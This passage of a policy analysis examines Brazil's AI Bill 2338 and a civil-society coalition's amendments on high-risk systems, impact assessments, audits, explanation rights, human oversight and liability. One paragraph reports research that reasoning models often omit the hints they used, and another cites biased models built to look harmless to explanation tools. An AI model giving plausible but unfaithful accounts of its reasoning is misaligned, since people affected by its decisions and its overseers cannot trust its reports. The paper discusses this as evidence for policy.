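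CDR's reasons do not fit the item very well. The brief discusses automated moderation, which works poorly in some languages, but moderation software removes or restricts posts and is not necessarily designed to keep people watching. CDR's concern for children and older people is more relevant to feeds that maximise engagement. A separate online safety law has addressed some of the same issues for children since March 2026.

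The item also depends on a system's objective, although CDR objects to a purpose test in the list of prohibited uses. The test is easier to apply here because engineers usually write down what a ranking system should maximise, and an auditor can look it up.

### Administrative software in the courts

Article 14 covers systems that help judges establish facts and apply the law where individual liberties or the rule of law are at risk, but it excludes systems that support administrative work. CDR wants to delete the exclusion because administrative software can also violate rights, especially access to justice. For example, a program that sorts appeals by subject could send an urgent case to the wrong queue, and the delay could affect the parties as much as the judgment.

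Deleting the exclusion could bring in trivial tools, such as one that books hearing rooms. The courts also have their own rules, and since 2020 the National Council of Justice has required them to check AI models for prejudice, according to Senado Federal. A narrower exclusion, limited to tools that cannot affect the outcome, priority or timing of a case, would meet CDR's concern with less burden.

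### The algorithmic impact assessment

Once the university program lands in the high-risk tier, it needs an algorithmic impact assessment. Article 24 of Pacheco's bill names four steps without defining them, but its list of required contents suggests what they would involve:

1. **Preparation.** The team describes how the program works, what benefits it offers and which applicants it affects.
2. **Understanding the risk.** It identifies known and foreseeable harms, estimates how likely and how serious they are, and tests for discrimination, for example against applicants from public schools.
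3. **Mitigation.** It changes the program or the way staff use it, then records and justifies the risk that remains.
4. **Monitoring.** It keeps testing after release and updates the assessment.

Both suppliers and organisations using the system would be responsible for this assessment. Assessors would need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence", and the authority could sometimes require external assessors. If the possible harm was hard to reverse, they would have to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. A public body would have to stop using a system if it could not eliminate or substantially reduce the risks.

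Article 25 of the Senate text keeps the assessment compulsory for high-risk systems but ties each company's duty to its role in the supply chain. The required minimum is shorter: the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. Regulation would specify more of the method. This lets the assessment be adapted to different sectors but makes its quality depend heavily on the regulator.

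In 2022, CDR recommended assessments at five points: at the start of design, when development ends, after a substantial change, before an organisation buys or uses the system, and periodically afterwards. The bill exempts research and development before release, which makes the earliest of these assessments hard to enforce. By the time the duty applies, the company has already chosen its data and built the model, and changes cost more.

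The coalition also wants affected groups, especially marginalised ones, to take part as soon as the team starts identifying risks. It fears that an assessment written only by insiders would become a technocratic exercise. Pacheco's bill required public consultation only when a company updated an assessment. It left it to the authority whether to require participation in the original assessment, when applicants' objections could have made the most difference.

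Pacheco would have made only the assessment's conclusions public, with trade secrets protected. For high-risk systems in the public sector, Azevedo and colleagues ask on CDR's behalf that the assessment itself be published online, along with the supplier's name, the price, the energy used and instructions for contesting the system's use. If a public university bought the admissions program, applicants could read the assessment before they applied.

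Some member organisations have published more detailed proposals of their own. LAPIN's submission to the jurists, *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas* (Picolo, Buarque and colleagues, 2022), makes recommendations on assessment methods and argues for a precautionary approach. The strong version of this approach would require a developer to resolve uncertainties about a system before using it. In the moderate version, which the submission associates with the EU's law, regulators act to reduce uncertainty and decide which risks are acceptable. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has published proposed changes to the bill's wording, with separate chapters on impact assessments and governance.

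### Whether assessments change anything

The best-known test of the idea is in Canada, where federal departments have had to complete an impact questionnaire and publish the results since 2020 before using many kinds of automated decision system. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review.

Compliance looks patchy. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University counted about 300 automated tools that the federal government had used or tested, when the official register held fewer than 20 assessments. The gap overstates non-compliance because the rules do not cover every tool, or older systems that have not been changed. Still, it suggests that requiring assessments achieves little if nobody checks for missing ones. The figures also don't show whether departments that completed assessments changed their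 systems as a result, which CDR would need to know.

### Audits and trade secrets

Azevedo and colleagues want outside audits because a company that assesses its own product has reasons to be lenient. These audits would examine an organisation's procedures, such as how its staff review decisions, the model and its training data, and the system's results. Auditors may be able to test results without access to the code. Azevedo and colleagues mention research that used bots to look for gender bias in the artists a music service recommended.

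CDR's headline demand is that the authority be able to audit systems regardless of trade secrets, but its proposed wording is more cautious. Auditors would have to keep what they learn confidential, and they could demand secret information only if the authority strictly needed it to check compliance and had a well-founded suspicion of a violation. Competitors could not use audits to obtain a company's code. The authority could also order a company to pay for an independent audit.

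Requiring suspicion before an audit can be a problem because the evidence needed to justify that suspicion may be inside the system. Complaints, tests of the system's results and a published impact assessment could provide that evidence, so the audit power is more useful if the earlier steps work.

The authority would also accredit research institutions to see audit data, under criteria open to public consultation. Azevedo and colleagues take the idea from the EU's Digital Services Act and support it with cases in which outsiders found problems that companies had missed. In one, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces, and independent researchers later confirmed the bias. Twitter largely abandoned automatic cropping in 2021.

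With access to a hospital's records, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used American health program underestimated how ill Black patients were. The program used patients' predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness, and less money was spent on Black patients with the same needs. The researchers could not have found this cause from a few individual decisions. They calculated that correcting the underestimate would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

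### An authority able to use these powers

In 2022, CDR was unsure whether Brazil needed another regulator, though it worried that a law without an independent one would not be enforced. By 2023 it had settled on an authority with its own budget, directors whom the government could not remove at will, and decisions that no ministry could overturn. The authority would need this independence because it would have to supervise other public bodies, including the police. CDR accepted the data protection authority, ANPD, as the regulator if it got more powers, money and expert staff.

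The government has taken some steps towards this. In September 2025 it turned ANPD into a regulatory agency by provisional measure and created 200 specialist posts, although the agency also took on enforcement of the new law on children's online safety. In December 2025 it sent Congress Bill 6.237/2025, which would make ANPD the coordinator of AI regulation and the regulator for areas that have none of their own. The bill also addresses a constitutional problem. Only the president can propose laws that give federal agencies new duties, so a court could otherwise strike down the supervisory chapter that senators wrote.

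The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, business, civil society and academics, published a separate note on Bill 2338 in March 2026. The note followed discussions among these sectors and recommended specific improvements to the text.

### Europe's delay

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start the duties in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

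The EU has postponed its high-risk regime but not abandoned it. Brazilian companies can reasonably ask why they should face similar duties sooner than European ones, and CDR cannot yet cite European results to show that the duties work. Still, the delay is a better argument for a realistic start date in Brazil than for a shorter list of high-risk systems or an optional check. It also gives CDR a practical reason to press now for ANPD's staff and budget, since companies will need guidance before they can be expected to complete assessments.

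## What people affected by a system could demand

An audit can show that a program treats a group of people badly, but it does not tell a rejected applicant what happened in their own case. Bill 2338 has a chapter on rights for that purpose. *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA Rol de Direitos*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's 2025 brief on rights, calls the chapter non-negotiable and rewrites four of its seven articles.

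### Two layers of rights

Article 5 of the Senate text gives three rights to anyone an AI system affects, whatever its risk tier. Article 6 gives three more, but only to people affected by high-risk systems.

| Right | What the person asks | What the organisation must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 5) | Am I dealing with an AI system? | A free, clear notice with standard icons, except for cybersecurity systems |
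| Privacy (Article 5) | What are you doing with my data? | Whatever the LGPD requires, such as access and correction |
| Non-discrimination (Article 5) | Does the system treat me worse because of who I am? | Correction of unlawful or abusive bias, direct or indirect |
| Explanation (Article 6) | Why did I get this result? | Enough intelligible information, free and in plain language, minus trade secrets |
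| Contestation (Article 6) | Will you look at this again? | A way to challenge the result and request a review |
| Human review (Article 6) | Will a person reconsider it? | A person's reconsideration, subject to context, risk and the state of the art |

People could enforce these rights through the regulator or the courts, individually or collectively. Article 8 also requires, whether or not anyone complains, that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand it, interpret its results and intervene.

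CGI.br points out that a system that is not high-risk, generative or general-purpose carries few duties beyond the first layer's three rights, which other laws already contain. For most people, then, the bill's main benefit depends on whether the system affecting them is on the high-risk list.

Pacheco's 2023 bill was more generous than the Senate text. It gave people a right to an explanation at every risk tier, and a right to request human review of any decision that significantly affected them. An explanation had to cover the data used and its source, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weight in that person's case, and how to contest the result. Organisations had 15 days to answer and could extend this once by another 15. The Senate text requires an answer within a "reasonable" time and leaves the details to regulators. Surprisingly, CDR doesn't ask in its brief for the list or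 the deadline to be restored, even though a rejected university applicant would have little use for an explanation that arrives after term has started.

Senators proposed both weaker and stronger rights. In *Complementação de Voto*, a report written shortly before the Senate vote, Gomes rejected an amendment that would have subjected Article 6 rights to tests such as technical feasibility and "utility". Gomes also rejected two amendments guaranteeing human review when software disciplines or dismisses a worker. Dismissed workers would still have some protection, because software used to decide on ending employment contracts is high risk.

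### What CDR would add

CDR wants human review at every tier because people can correct discriminatory results. Its wording covers human "determination, review and participation" in AI decisions, subject to context and the state of the art. The reference to context would presumably exclude a request to review a music playlist, but regulators would have to work out what else it excludes. The 2023 bill was clearer because it required a legal or otherwise significant effect on the person, and CDR could ask for that condition to be restored.

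The coalition would also give everyone a right to information about what a system can and cannot do, so they can judge how far to trust it. For example, a patient could learn that the developer of a clinic's symptom checker had tested it only on adults. Providing this information should take little extra work, since a responsible developer already knows its product's limits.

Another addition would require companies to tell people prominently when they use their information to train, improve or validate an AI system, and would let people refuse. Coalizão Direitos na Rede derives this from the LGPD, which gives people control over their data, and from the consumer code's right to information. In July 2024 ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier to refuse. The episode suggests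 that the demand is workable, but that existing law can achieve much of it.

Research is a harder case. CDR's wording covers tests and research, but the bill exempts work before release. A hospital that trains a diagnostic tool on old scans may be unable to reach the patients. If some groups refuse more often than others, the tool may work less well for them. The wording also leaves unclear what a company must do when someone refuses after the training is finished.

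Article 5 also requires systems *aimed at* vulnerable groups to use simple language and serve those groups' best interests. CDR would extend this to every system that *affects* them, since a product can harm children or older people without being designed for them. This makes sense for simple language, but the best-interests duty is harder to extend. A bank's credit-scoring program affects many older people, and it can't serve the best interests of each one if it refuses some of them credit.

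### People who never chose the system

Under the 2023 bill, people would receive information before contracting for or using a system. Azevedo and colleagues objected that this could leave out a pedestrian whose face a camera scans, or a person whose credit profile a bank evaluates. Neither chose the software, and the pedestrian can avoid it only by staying off the street. The note proposed a duty to inform people whenever they interact with a system or it processes their personal data.

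The Senate partly answered this objection by defining an affected person as anyone on whom a system has a direct or indirect impact. But the right to information in Article 5 still concerns people's "interactions" with AI, and a bank could argue that a customer does not interact with a program that scores her in the background. CDR's right to information about a system's limits has no such condition, but it would help her only if she knew the program existed, so the 2023 proposal is still better on this point.

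Azevedo and colleagues warn of "opacity through transparency", in which a company discloses so much that nobody can read it all. A bank could answer a question about a refused loan with 80 pages of technical documentation and claim to have complied. The note proposes concise information in plain language, with a way to request more, especially for high-risk systems.

CDR does not fully follow its own advice. The 2023 note kept the bill's seven compulsory topics and added an open-ended eighth for anything else a person might need to exercise their rights or obtain compensation. The 2025 brief adds more information at every tier. People already click through cookie notices without reading them, and they may do the same with notices about AI. A short explanation when a decision goes against someone would probably help more than a long notice beforehand.

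### Systems that nobody can explain or supervise

Article 6 says that organisations will implement its rights "considering the state of the art". Coalizão Direitos na Rede considers this a contradiction, because a company could escape a duty by saying its own product is too opaque. It quotes a note by the civil society groups Ação Educativa and ABONG to argue that nobody should deploy a system whose developers and users cannot provide even a minimal explanation.

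The coalition takes the same position on human oversight. Article 8 waives oversight if it is provably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company adopts effective alternatives. CDR would keep systems that qualify for this waiver off the market.

CDR's redraft does not fully carry out these arguments. On explanation, it deletes the paragraph about the state of the art but does not add a ban in its place. The deletion also removes a duty to take effective and proportionate measures in every case, while the phrase "state of the art" remains in the right to human review. On oversight, the redraft adds a ban, but only on making a system available "on the market", so a bank that builds a scoring program for its own use could argue that the ban does not apply.

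#### Trade secrets

Azevedo and colleagues report that many critics see talk of "black boxes" as an excuse for protecting trade secrets. A strict rule would work well against a company that can explain its product but prefers not to. Yet CDR leaves in place the sentence in Article 6 that protects trade secrets in explanations.

The EU's highest court found a more useful compromise in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company must explain intelligibly how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Brazil could write the same procedure into Article 6.

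#### How good explanations are

Credit scoring could probably pass CDR's test. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin describe a contest in which the American scoring company FICO asked teams to explain complex credit models. Rudin's team built a model simple enough for people to follow, and it was about as accurate as the complex ones.

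With more complex systems, developers often use software that estimates afterwards which inputs mattered most. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that popular methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built deliberately biased models that looked harmless when explained by two widely used methods. A company could therefore meet a duty to explain with a wrong explanation.

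Language models have a similar problem. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time when it used one. If a recruiter asks a chatbot why it rejected a CV, the answer may sound sensible but omit the real reason.

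A strict version of CDR's rule could keep useful products from patients. A program that finds tumours on scans may be accurate in careful trials even if nobody can say exactly how it reaches each result. The 2023 note itself says that outsiders can judge whether a system is legal by examining its training data and testing its results, without knowing how it reaches each one. The case for requiring an explanation is stronger when people need reasons in order to respond, as they do when a bank or an employer turns them down.

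#### How well people catch errors

Ben Green examined 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight such policies expect of them. He also argues that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposes that before agencies deploy an algorithm, they justify using one at all and prove that their form of oversight works.

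An experiment for the European Commission supports Green's view. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

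People do better in some settings. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examines a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. They had other information about the families, which may explain why.

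This evidence favours human review more than general oversight. Someone who contests a decision can bring documents that the program never received, while an overseer may have little besides the program's own output. The evidence also shows a weakness in CDR's ban, because a system can permit oversight and still do harm if the overseers miss its errors. Green's requirement to prove that the oversight works would address this weakness.

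The Senate also dropped a useful sentence from the 2023 bill about making overseers aware that people tend to trust machines too much. For police use of biometrics, CGI.br recommends that reviewers give individual reasons and leave an auditable record of their actions. The same requirements would make it harder for a bank to approve its software's decisions without examining them.

The effect of CDR's wording also depends on what counts as oversight. An automatic safety device on an electricity network may have to act within a fraction of a second. The wording would ban such a device if a person had to approve each action, but could allow it if engineers only had to monitor it and be able to switch it off. CDR should specify the second meaning.

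### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's scoring program rejects a retired woman's application for a R$5,000 loan because a credit bureau has listed a stranger's unpaid debt under her name. She knows that she was refused, but not why.

| What she could demand | LGPD, Article 20 | Senate text, with credit scoring off the high-risk list | CDR's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the system | Criteria and procedures, on request | Notice of her "interactions" with AI | The same notice, plus the system's capabilities and limits |
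| Reasons for the refusal | Criteria and procedures, minus trade secrets | Only what the LGPD gives | A full explanation if scoring is high risk, or possibly if she shows danger or harm |
| A second look | Yes, if the decision was solely automated | Only what the LGPD gives | Yes |
| A human reviewer | No | No | Yes, at every tier |

Article 20 of the LGPD could help a bank customer whose record wrongly includes a stranger's debt. If the bank's explanation reveals the debt, she can have the record corrected and ask for a review. But the article covers only decisions made *solely* by automated means, so the bank might say that an employee took the final decision, even if that employee only clicked a button. If the bank withholds the explanation as a trade secret, an ANPD audit for discrimination wouldn't necessarily uncover the mistaken debt.

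The bank may also let software do the review. The LGPD originally required a human reviewer, but the government removed the requirement by provisional measure in 2018. Congress tried to restore it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the clause, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. CDR is asking deputies to reconsider a question on which its side has already lost once, and lenders will probably repeat the same objection. Limiting human review to people who contest a refusal would reduce the cost.

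The Senate text leaves her LGPD rights intact but adds little to them. She could try to invoke Article 6 by arguing that a loan is an "essential" private service, a category on the high-risk list. The argument looks weak, because Pacheco listed essential services and credit scoring separately, and the Senate kept only essential services.

CDR proposes two ways to give her the rights in Article 6. The simpler one is to put credit scoring back on the high-risk list. The other is a new paragraph under which those rights "may" apply at any tier if someone shows danger or actual harm. CDR justifies it by saying that harm from lower-risk systems is hard to predict. But the woman may need an explanation to discover the mistaken debt, and this paragraph might require her to prove harm before she could get one. If the refusal itself counted as harm, almost any unfavourable decision would trigger the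 rights, and the tiers would matter much less. The 2023 bill's test of a significant effect would avoid both problems.

The consumer AI bill that a Chamber committee approved on 23 June 2026 might also help her. According to TeleSíntese, the text by deputy David Soares would let consumers ask for the criteria behind automated decisions, including credit decisions, subject to trade secrets. They could also appeal and request human review. These rights are close to what CDR wants for her, and they would not depend on a risk tier. Consumers could also have their personal data deleted from AI systems, except for information in the credit system. The exception is reasonable because borrowers could otherwise erase their defaults, and she needs a correction rather than a deletion.

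### Who pays for the harm

A corrected decision may come too late to undo the damage. Pacheco proposed two rules for compensation. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable for harm in proportion to their part in causing it, even if they had been careful. For other systems, the law would presume that the company was at fault unless it proved that it had acted properly. Companies could also avoid liability if the victim or a third party was solely responsible.

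Presumed fault addresses much of CDR's complaint about Bill 21/2020, which would generally have required victims to prove fault. The two sides still have a reason to dispute the risk tier, because it determines who bears the loss from an error that reasonable care would not have prevented. Idec (2024), a consumer organisation that belongs to the coalition but was speaking for itself, wanted strict and joint liability for all AI systems. Joint liability would let a victim claim the full amount from either the supplier or the operator, without working out each one's share.

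The Senate removed the split. Under the liability chapter Gomes drafted, the consumer code continues to govern harm to consumers, and the Civil Code and special laws govern the rest. Judges must consider the system's autonomy, its risk tier and the kind of organisation involved. The Civil Code already allows strict liability for inherently risky activities, so someone harmed by a high-risk system could still benefit from it, but would have to persuade a judge that it applied.

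A judge would have to shift the burden of proof from the victim to the other side if the victim is in a weak position or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. This shift would cover all the requirements for liability, apparently including the link between the system and the harm, whereas the 2023 presumption covered only fault.

The Senate's decision to drop strict liability for high-risk AI systems makes little difference to a woman refused credit over a mistaken debt. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held in 2014 that lenders and credit databases can be strictly and jointly liable when they wrongly refuse credit because of incorrect or outdated data. Someone arrested after a false face match can rely on the constitution, which makes the state strictly liable for harm its agents cause. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software has neither protection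 and lost the most from the Senate's change.
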